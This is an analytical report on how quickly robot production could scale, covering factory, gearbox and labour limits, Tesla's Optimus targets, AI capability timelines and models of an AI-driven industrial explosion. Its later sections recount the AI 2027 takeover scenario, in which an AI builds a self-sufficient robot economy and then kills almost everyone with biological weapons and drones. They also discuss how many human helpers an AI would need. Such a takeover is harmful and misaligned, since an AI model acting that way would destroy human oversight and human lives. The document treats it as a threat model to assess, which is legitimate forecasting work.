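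The meaning of "humanoid" may also change before then, since Brooks expects sellers to keep using the name for wheeled machines with grippers. A company could then announce that it has built a million humanoids without having built the kind of machine it promised in 2025. Anyone recording a forecast now should specify whether the robot must have legs and fingers.

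## Estimating how fast robots could be built

A company can send better software to every robot in a fleet overnight, but the robots have to be built first. How long that takes depends on factories, workers and parts, which are easier to measure than progress in dexterity. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) use such measures to estimate how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They don't estimate when that will happen, so anyone using their figures to forecast a date has to add the time until robots gain that ability.

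### What factories built in 2025

| Type of robot | Built in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |

The humanoid figure is higher than Omdia's estimate of about 13,000 shipments, perhaps because makers keep some of the robots they build.

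The simplest projection assumes that the doubling time never changes:

future output = present output × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time)

If humanoid output doubles every six months, it will double 12 times in six years, and 16,000 × 2¹² is about 65 million a year. Denain and Rivière get about 75 million for 2031, which would take a doubling time of 5.9 months. The projection is very sensitive to the doubling time. If output doubled every nine months, it would reach about 4 million a year, and if it doubled once a year, about 1 million.

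Denain and Rivière distrust their own estimate of 75 million. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want today's humanoids for research or publicity, and such demand won't support millions of sales. On the other hand, humanoid production is growing faster than production of many other products did at the same stage, and makers have hardly begun to invest in highly automated production lines.

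Growth may already be slowing. In February 2026 the Swiss bank UBS forecast demand for 30,000 humanoids that year, or 40,000 in its most optimistic case, according to *UBS Identifies When Humanoid Robots Will Invade Factory Floors* (2026). Two more doublings would have meant 64,000. However, these figures are only forecasts, and UBS expected the surge to come in 2027 and 2028.

The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable because customers buy them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers have undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90 percent, and the cheapest models cost about $1,600.

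Denain and Rivière also project 24 million four-legged robots and 312 million drones for 2031, but the doubling times in the table give only about 12 million and 73 million. They don't explain the difference in their main text, so the lower figures are safer to use for a world without a shock.

### How wars have sped up production

A demand shock is a sudden, large rise in demand, caused, for example, by a war or a leap in what robots can do. Denain and Rivière collected six cases and compared the factor by which annual output grew before and after each shock. The acceleration is the factor after the shock divided by the factor before it.

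| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small piloted (FPV) drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
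| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière take a range of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases they consider most comparable. Rubber and drones fall outside it. The rubber industry started from almost nothing, which makes any growth rate look high, and it still took four years to build, even with government money and wartime urgency.

The growth rate of 32 percent a year in the drone row doesn't fit well with Denain and Rivière's own account of Ukrainian production, which went from small workshops to more than 2 million drones a year. The row may cover a much wider market. Either way, the figure is a poor reason to think that drone production responds slowly to war.

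Output of four-legged robots doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying this by the acceleration range of 1.4 to 2.2 gives growth of 3.2-fold to 5.1-fold a year, so output would double every five to seven months. Denain and Rivière give five to eight months, and 10 to 16 months for mature products such as robotic arms and drones.

They are unsure whether these cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. A machine that could replace manual workers would be worth far more than anything in the table, so companies would spend more to remove each obstacle. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made.

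### How long a factory takes to build

Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes at least two years.

The quickest way to start producing robots in the West is to convert an old car plant, which takes about six to ten months. Tesla's timeline fits this estimate. Its first Optimus robots came off the new line at Fremont about nine months after it announced that it would convert part of the plant, though the line is still far from full speed.

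To estimate how much factory space robots need, Denain and Rivière use Agility's plant in Oregon, which covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. They count only 60 percent of that target, which gives about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to a car plant's 0.1 vehicles. Building 10 million humanoids a year would then take about 110 million square feet, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

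That calculation assumes a level of output that Agility is nowhere near achieving. The comparison with car plants makes the assumption reasonable only for a robot that someone already knows how to mass-produce.

Labour looks like a smaller problem. Denain and Rivière expect 20 such factories to need about 40,000 workers to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to run. Scaling up from the 500 staff Agility plans for its small plant gives nearly 800,000, though larger factories should need fewer people per robot. A large industrial country that badly wanted robots could find even that many workers.

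### Why gearboxes run out first

Robots would hardly affect the market for most of their parts. Factories make about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of them. Batteries, bearings and wiring are similarly plentiful.

The exception is the reducer, a precision gearbox that turns a motor's speed into the force a joint needs. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers. Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each type by the number in a fairly simple humanoid.

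| Type of reducer | Typical place | World output a year | Needed per humanoid | Most humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs and other load-bearing joints | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and other tight spaces | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

A robot needs all three types of reducer, so the supply of the scarcest limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the output of 2025. The real limit is lower, because the calculation assumes that every reducer in the world goes into a humanoid, leaving none for industrial arms or other machines.

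Dexterous hands would lower the estimate further. Denain and Rivière's sample robot doesn't have them, and the two estimate that hands as complex as those of Optimus could multiply the number of reducers per robot by three or more. Finger joints also need much smaller gears than today's suppliers mostly make. However, warehouse robots may manage with simple grippers.

Reducers are hard to make, but much easier than computer chips. Their tolerances are measured in micrometres, not nanometres, and the factories don't need clean rooms. Suppliers' current plans would roughly double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible after a demand shock, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

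Other parts would then start to run short. Today's output of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure the force and position of a joint, is enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year. Building 5 million would require four times as many of both. Public data on these parts is limited, though, so the true output may be higher.

Governments can also cut off the supply of a part that is physically plentiful. According to Fortune, Musk said in 2025 that Chinese export licences for the rare-earth magnets in Optimus's arm motors were holding up the robot. China controlled about 92 percent of the world's production of these magnets. This limit could badly delay an American fleet without slowing a Chinese one. Denain and Rivière don't discuss it in their main text.

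### What a shock in 2027 could produce by 2030

Suppose robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Denain and Rivière assume that by then the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year and that growth has slowed to one doubling every nine months. Three years of wartime acceleration would raise output to between 10 million and 30 million a year. Their final estimate is lower because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories and expanding the supply of reducers.

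| Yearly rate by the end of 2030 | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Only if much goes unusually well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | About 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The lowest humanoid range is cautious, since the reducer makers' existing plans would already support it. The drone figures are higher partly because workshops can build drones without special factories. The main drone part that could run short is the propeller, which is far easier to make than a reducer.

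These figures are robots built per year, not robots in use. If output rose smoothly from 200,000 a year to 3 million, factories would build about 3 million humanoids over the three years, or fewer if most of the growth came late. That might be enough for a ruler to police a country, but it would be barely enough for an AI that needs millions of robots in mines, power stations and factories, even if they all worked.

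Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimates a much higher ceiling, based on the weight of cars produced each year. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at 1,500 kilograms each. If car factories could turn half of that weight into 80-kilogram robots, they could make about 840 million robots a year. A reader objected that people would still want cars, and that a robot has more motors and joints than a car.

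The second objection is more damaging. Denain and Rivière's figures for factory space suggest that a square foot of factory produces about as many humanoids as cars, so converting every car plant in the world would yield around 80 million robots a year, about a tenth of Todd's figure. Even that estimate leaves out the shortage of reducers. Todd's figure is better read as the most robots the available metal would allow than as a forecast of production.

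### Testing Tesla's million robots a year

The Fremont line is designed to make a million robots a year. That is twice as many humanoids as the whole world could build with today's supply of reducers, and five times the worldwide rate Denain and Rivière expect at the end of 2027. Musk has not promised to reach it next year. 东方财富网's *FSD入华、与SpaceX合并进展、机器人量产，马斯克在股东大会回应一切* (2026) reported that he called a million the line's final target. He also said that almost every part of the robot was a new design, which Tesla must either make itself or teach a supplier to make.

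Reaching the target by 2030 looks possible but very ambitious. Tesla alone would have to build between a third and two thirds of the output that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable, in a market that Chinese companies now dominate. Tesla's record is another reason for caution. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*, recalled that Tesla reached its goal of building 5,000 Model 3s a week about half a year late. The Optimus line is meant to reach about four times that rate, and Tesla has already missed most of its target dates for the robot.

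Gear supply may be a bigger obstacle than Denain and Rivière's figures suggest. After Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, the Chinese business daily Yicai (2026) reported in *马斯克重磅表态* that a million robots would need about 14 million strain wave reducers, six times the world's output. Some Chinese coverage attributed this figure to Musk, but it may not be Tesla's. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that a questioner raised the need for many millions of gears, and that Musk replied that Tesla was inventing new ways to make them.

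Fourteen million gears for a million robots is 14 per robot, close to the 12 in Denain and Rivière's sample robot, so the disagreement is about supply. If 14 million gears is six times world output, the world makes only about 2.3 million a year, around a fifth of Denain and Rivière's estimate of 12 million.

The two numbers may count different things. If the average industrial arm used four strain wave reducers, the 570,000 arms built in 2025 would have needed about 2.3 million. The lower figure could therefore cover only reducers for industrial robots, and the higher one could include reducers of every size and for every use. This is a guess, and an old or narrow market survey could also explain the gap.

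| | World makes 12 million a year | World makes 2.3 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Increase needed for a million Optimus robots | About 1.2 times today's output | 6 times |
| Most humanoids a year, at 12 gears each | 1 million | About 190,000 |
| The same after a fourfold increase by 2030 | 4 million | About 800,000 |
| The same after a 10- to 30-fold increase | 10–30 million | About 2–6 million |

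If the lower figure is right, strain wave reducers become the scarcest part, and suppliers' current plans would not support even the 1.5 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable. Reaching that output would take a demand shock. Anyone whose estimate depends on millions of humanoids by 2030 should check the lower figure before almost any other.

Tesla could escape the shortage by making its own gears. Musk told shareholders that some of its new processes were more than ten times as efficient as existing ones and worked to micrometre precision, according to Cailianshe's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026). He gave no production figures. Cutting one kind of gear ten times as efficiently would help a lot if it works at scale, but Tesla would still need the motors, sensors and hands.

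### Robots that build robots, and robots that break

Denain and Rivière mostly leave out the effect of robots helping to build more robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of production. They also assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the factories, so a very capable AI in charge might produce robots sooner than they estimate.

They don't include repair, which works in the other direction. Once a fleet stops growing, its size is roughly the number of robots built each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. At 3 million a year, the fleet would be 15 million if robots last five years, but only 250,000 if they wear out after a month, a problem Musk says Tesla still has to rule out.

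Replacing worn joints would be cheaper than replacing whole robots, but the spare parts would come from the same suppliers as the parts for new robots. If a million humanoids needed new planetary reducers every two years, the replacements alone would use up the world's current output of 3 million a year.

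## Asking whether stronger AI would remove the delays

Much stronger AI might run robot factories better than the human managers that Denain and Rivière assume, and it might also solve the problems with hands, repairs and rare failures that have held robots back. The argument that it would usually has four steps:

1. AI will soon match people at cognitive work, meaning anything a person can do at a computer.
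2. AI that capable can design robots, train them and operate them.
3. Robots can then build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power stations they need.
4. The missed forecasts for cars and humanoids are therefore a poor guide, because people did all the engineering in those years.

There is good evidence that AI will match people at most computer work within a few years. The evidence that robots will quickly follow is much weaker, and it comes mostly from calculations of what would happen once the hardest engineering is done.

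### How soon AI could match people at computer work

AI is improving very fast at software tasks. METR tracks a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

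A computer can check the answers to most of these tasks, and models do worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing which robot hand design to pursue is probably closer to these judgement tasks than to writing code, because engineers don't learn whether they chose well until much later.

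AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task) within a year.

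The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relied heavily on METR's estimate when it revised its dates in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks and be able to do all white-collar work.

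The AI 2027 forecasters have changed their minds several times. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, and they later raised that figure to 75 percent. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The 2027 date is therefore a well-informed guess that could easily move again. But even if it is wrong by several years, AI would match people at most computer work far sooner than sceptics like Lee expect capable robots to arrive.

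### From computer work to physical work

Binder claims that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because of the skills those jobs require. Some, such as mechanical engineering and animation, require spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move, and others require real-time control. People have also shown for decades what machines can do under competent control. They have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later built underwater structures and performed surgery from a distance. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch.

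The prosthetic hook is good evidence against Brooks's claim that useful hands need a rich sense of touch. The evidence is incomplete, though, because the wearer can feel the pull of the cable and may have a natural hand on the other side.

Teleoperation is a more direct test because a human mind controls an existing robot. When Physical Intelligence's most experienced teleoperators first folded shirts with a pair of industrial arms, they succeeded about 81 percent of the time, and they would have improved with practice. So an AI as clever as a person could probably do many household jobs with today's hardware, but less reliably than someone using their own hands. Better control would also do little to fix a robot hand that wears out after a month.

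Robots do not seem to be improving as fast as software. In the Forethought research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, while AI algorithms do so every year or less. They give three reasons for expecting physical work to be automated later: it is more varied than the computer work in key fields such as AI research, recordings of it are expensive to collect, and computer work avoids real-world frictions.

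The best success rate of Google DeepMind's small robot model on robots that were new to it rose from 33 to 76 percent in about a year, so its failure rate fell from 67 to 24 percent. If the failure rate kept falling by the same proportion each year, the model would need five or six more years to get down to one failure in a thousand attempts. This estimate is rough because it relies on two results from one company, and it may be too short because rare failures usually take longer to remove than common ones. METR's measure counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time, which is far too unreliable for a robot carrying pans of hot oil.

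Stronger AI could still speed up robotics, for instance by building better simulators and finding the causes of failures sooner. Advances in software ability should therefore lead to later advances in robot ability, but METR's 3.6 months is not a sensible doubling time for robots.

### The three stages of an industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production once AI and robots build more robots and factories. In Davidson and Hadshar's scenario, AI first directs human workers. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots, and eventually nanotechnology (machines on an atomic scale) builds almost anything. They present this as rough work and have limited confidence in it.

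They expect AI direction alone to raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would carry cameras and microphones, and AI would advise each of them from moment to moment while it reorganised the factory around them. The figure comes from multiplying three gains:

- The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good advice might double output per worker.
- The best firms are about three times as productive as the average.
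- Office workers whose jobs AI has taken could switch to manual work, which might double the manual workforce.

Multiplying 2 × 3 × 2 gives 12, which they round to 10.

A tenfold gain looks too high. The best firms may do well partly because they hire the best workers, in which case the first two gains overlap. Binder later used American productivity data for the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 essay series. He found that a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces only about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs, and he thinks AI could close about a third of the gaps between plants. His measure counts machines and materials as well as labour, so it should show smaller gaps than a measure of labour alone. But materials matter here, because a factory can't make ten times as many cars without far more steel, however well AI directs its workers.

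For the robot factories, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. One compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note prints both figures in billions, evidently by mistake). If all that output were new factories and equipment, manufacturing could copy itself in

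5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2 years

They think superhuman management could cut this by a factor of two to four, which gives a year or less.

The other method is to estimate how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with expert AI in control, perhaps do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one or two years, because the robots would also have to build new factories, and building quickly costs more. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would do the office work that currently adds to a robot's price.

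Both methods assume that the robots can already do everything a manual worker does. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in their main text that the first doubling would take around a year, but at the end of their appendix they say "a few years". Either would be much faster than the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots, which took six years.

They expect later doublings to come faster, because makers learn to build things more cheaply as they build more of them. Judging from other industries, they think the number of robots would have to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the number of robots would be doubling about every three weeks after about five and a half years. It would reach that pace in under two years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling,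 and in more than nine years if that took five doublings.

One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that superintelligent engineers might learn much faster than the people behind these historical numbers. But learning could also be slower, because engineers in those industries usually had years between doublings to study what had gone wrong, and a robot population that doubled every month would leave almost no time for that.

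The case for the nanotechnology stage is based on how quickly living things reproduce. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks, so physics evidently allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly. These examples don't show how to design a machine that can do the same, or how long it would take to find out.

### Binder's estimate from the accounts of American industry

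Binder starts from a much more detailed picture of production, using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium and the aluminium that goes into aircraft. Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed the method, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

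In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder combined the American tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, with data on each industry's equipment and how fast it wears out. He then calculated how fast the whole system could copy itself if machines did all the work. As a toy example, suppose an economy's equipment is worth $100 and makes $90 of goods a year. If production uses up $20 of them and repairs take another $10, the remaining $60 can become new equipment, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.6 a year. With continuous growth,

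doubling time = 0.69 ÷ growth rate

which gives about 14 months. Binder's real calculation does this for every industry at once and adds one complication after another.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time, plants used as today | Doubling time, plants staffed day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
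| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The cost of the robots has little effect on the doubling time. Binder assumes $30,000 for each robot body, but even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much as he assumes, the doubling time at today's level of use rises only from 1.2 to 2.1 years. This partly answers Lee's worry about robots wearing out, since replacing robots more often is much like paying more for each one, but only if machines can make the repairs.

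These rates assume an economy that already produces the right mix of goods, which today's doesn't. Machinery is about 1 percent of American output and would have to be about 17 percent. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models this change, using energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. With realistic delays and saving, energy output in the model takes four to five years to double the first time and about half as long to double again. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and, if plants run day and night, reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive and factories to hire more people in the short run, because everyone would be bidding for the same machinery.

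He thinks the eventual pace could be faster still, with doublings every four to eight months, if factories dropped methods that make sense only when labour is expensive. An automated economy would not need offices, for example. It might also do better with a steel mill from 1947, which used many more workers but much less machinery per ton of steel.

Binder's calculation starts from the point when AI and robots can do every job in the supply chain. He acknowledges that economists who forecast slow growth may be right that full automation won't happen, and says this is a disagreement about technology. His calculation is strong evidence that a fully automated economy could grow quickly, but it provides no evidence about when such an economy will exist.

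### Energy, materials, chips and regulation

Energy is the most serious physical limit, and Binder identifies it as the tightest bottleneck with current technology in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Building an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the world's oil. Switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18, and switching to nuclear power would lengthen it to about 17. The solar figure is too optimistic, because four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, as Binder agreed when a reader pointed this out.

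Davidson and Hadshar put the final limit on the number of robots at 100 trillion, assuming that robots could use 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and that each needed 100 watts, like a human body. Binder assumes about a kilowatt per robot, which cuts the limit to 10 trillion. Neither figure includes the energy to run the factories, but the limit is too high to affect any of the dangers.

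Metals would limit growth less than energy. As the best deposits run out, Binder expects mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc to need two to three times as much equipment, and iron about 1.5 times as much. Together, these increases would barely change the growth rate. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised harder cases. One calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy, which matters because gold is important in electronics. Another thought advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, because chip-making is complex and new plants take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment such an economy needs, but acknowledged that he hadn't studied them in detail and that his broad industry categories could hide a shortage. This is a weakness, since robots can't run without chips.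 The shortage of reducers would be just as easy to miss in tables that group gearboxes with other machinery.

Another reader asked who would buy all these goods, since people don't want a new car every other day. The most convincing reply was that rival powers could spend without limit on an arms race. If so, an industrial explosion is most likely during an arms race, when its products would be most dangerous.

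Binder accepts that regulation will slow all of this, but he doubts that it could stop it, because a state or country that allowed the robots would quickly become much richer than one that banned them. Forethought, introducing a podcast interview with him, says the economy would still double every year under heavy regulation. His table of construction delays partly supports this, since the economy would still double in about 18 months even if buildings took about four years to finish. But his faster estimate of four to eight months assumes that AI eliminates regulatory delay entirely. The model also can't represent officials refusing outright, as California did when it banned Waymo from driving on freeways.

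### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) give dates for the whole sequence in their scenario *AI 2027*. They have since stressed that 2027 was only the single year they thought most likely, and that their median dates were somewhat later. In the version where companies keep racing, AI matches the best programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent in December.

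Next, in 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans everything and governments waive the usual rules. High salaries attract many human workers, and AI instructs them through phones and smart glasses in every detail of building the factories. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million new robots a month.

The main precedent *AI 2027* cites is the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. Its main evidence for growth rates is that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. From this, it estimates that a fully independent robot economy would double in about a year, and that one able to trade with people would double faster. But the weight of a factory's output is a poor measure of how fast the factory could reproduce, because a car is much simpler than the factory that made it.

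The scenario reaches a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, about a year after superintelligence. Denain and Rivière think 5 to 10 million humanoids a year is plausible three years after a leap in robots' abilities. In Binder's model, the total reaches 20 million after about four years. The scenario is much faster than either estimate, unless many of its robots are simple ones such as drones, which factories were already making at a rate of more than a million a month in 2025. Superintelligent designers might explain the difference, but nobody can check that in advance.

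In mid-2030, the AI in this scenario kills almost everyone with biological weapons rather than conquering them with robots, and drones hunt down the survivors. It could have released a pathogen much earlier, but by 2030 it has a robot economy that can run without human workers.

In their November 2026 forecast update, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. This supports the scenario's dates for AI research, but it is much weaker evidence about the million robots a month, which depend on factories and parts as well as software.

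### Cotra and Lee on AI that needs no people

Cotra and Lee give very different dates for self-sufficient AI. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years and could well come sooner. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree less about AI's intelligence than one would expect from these numbers. According to Cotra, Lee had written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he thinks it would lack the bodies. Cotra replied that if AI became clever enough to use the humanoids companies already make, the main question would become how many of them there are, and production is growing.

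Lee's doubts about robot bodies extend beyond today's clumsy hands. He pointed out that aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways, but nobody is close to building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Human bodies may be similarly hard to match. They can work for decades, and a cut finger heals, whereas no manufactured hand can repair itself. This is a good reason to think robots will stay worse than people at some jobs. But aeroplanes changed the world without landing on branches, and Lee himself said that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs.

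Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production is under way, but he was less willing to predict when robots would become easy to repair. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with a person's abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. Binder's model reaches that range in about eight years, so the two do not differ much on production. Most of Lee's 50 years must be the wait for the prototype, which much stronger AI could plausibly shorten.

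Their disagreement about tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down, is harder to settle. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this know-how because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error.

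Lee wasn't sure the profits would be so large, because chip factories have probably automated most of their routine work already and new robots might not make them run much faster. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, pointed out that efforts to make more chips in America are short of trained staff. Cotra added that AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, which isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. Cotra has the stronger argument here, since AI would probably work alongside the experts for years before it had to do without them. It is less clear that anyone would pay to automate every obscure supplier and mine, a problem Collier raised. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would learn such jobs together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay-writing at about the same time.

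Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than a humanoid. In reply to a similar objection, Binder argues that if people had to do only one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could support a 20-fold increase in production, and AI would probably be able to do the last task by then. This is a strong argument about economic growth, but it gives little reason to expect self-sufficiency, because an economy could grow 20-fold and still collapse if its human workers disappeared. A ruler could therefore have an enormous robot army while AI as a whole still depended on people.

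In Cotra's other route, AI skips humanoids and develops tiny machines that copy themselves. She doesn't think anyone can give this a very low probability. Davidson and Hadshar place nanotechnology after the robot factories, but on Cotra's route something like it would come first.

Lee and Cotra do agree on some of the evidence that would change their minds. Both want to follow how many humanoids companies make and how capable those robots are. Lee would pay particular attention to cost and ease of repair. If specialised robots advance quickly but companies build few humanoids, he will conclude that people remain essential. Cotra would also follow the quality of robot hands, and would move her dates later if general-purpose robotics stopped improving.

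She would most like a detailed count of the people AI depends on. She guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI could rely on a small group of coerced or willing helpers. By that measure, much of the danger would arrive before AI was fully self-sufficient.

### Delays that stronger AI would leave in place

Some of the delays to robotaxis had little to do with a shortage of good engineers. RAND calculated that a car needs to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate its safety, and that requirement applies however good the car's designer is. Engineers can test many robot motors at once and work them hard to find out whether they will last five years, but the tests still take time. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, and six years later it operated in only 15 cities.

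Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a general argument for expecting this kind of delay. They call AI transformative, but expect its effects on society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. They want to take seriously both AI's potential and the obstacles between a capability and its use, two attitudes that people often treat as opposites. In their view, many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously when they predict a century of progress in a few years.

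Binder thinks slow adoption would add a delay of only a few years, which is small compared with the uncertainty about whether AI will match people in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AI workers to spread like newly hired staff rather than like a new kind of machine. This comparison is persuasive for office work, where a new AI worker needs little more than an account, but a robot also needs floor space, charging, spare parts and permission to be near people.

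Kapoor and colleagues' view fits commercial fleets much better than an army at war, because companies answer to customers, insurers and regulators. Governments at war have changed whole industries within a few years, and the special zones in *AI 2027* are meant to get around slow institutions. Past delays are therefore still a good guide to how quickly companies will put working robots into homes and streets in peacetime, but a poor guide to how quickly a determined government could build robots once AI had solved the engineering.

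## Turning the evidence into a dated estimate

Musk's latest forecast is that Tesla will be making a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. We can use the records of earlier forecasts to correct a date like this if we define a clear test for whether the forecast came true. Here the test is whether, by 31 December 2027, Tesla has delivered at least 1,000 robots to other companies and at least half of those robots work full shifts without an operator.

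### The chance of being on time

Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns a past record into a probability for the next case:

chance of success = (past successes + 1) ÷ (past cases + 2)

It suits someone who starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. The extra numbers stop a short record from producing a probability of exactly 0 or 100 percent.

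Brooks counts 18 self-driving forecasts on his chart that have come due, and all of them missed their dates. The rule then gives the next forecast a 1 ÷ 20, or 5 percent, chance of being met on time. But all 18 concerned one technology and probably failed for similar reasons. If they count as a single failure, the rule gives 1 ÷ 3, or 33 percent.

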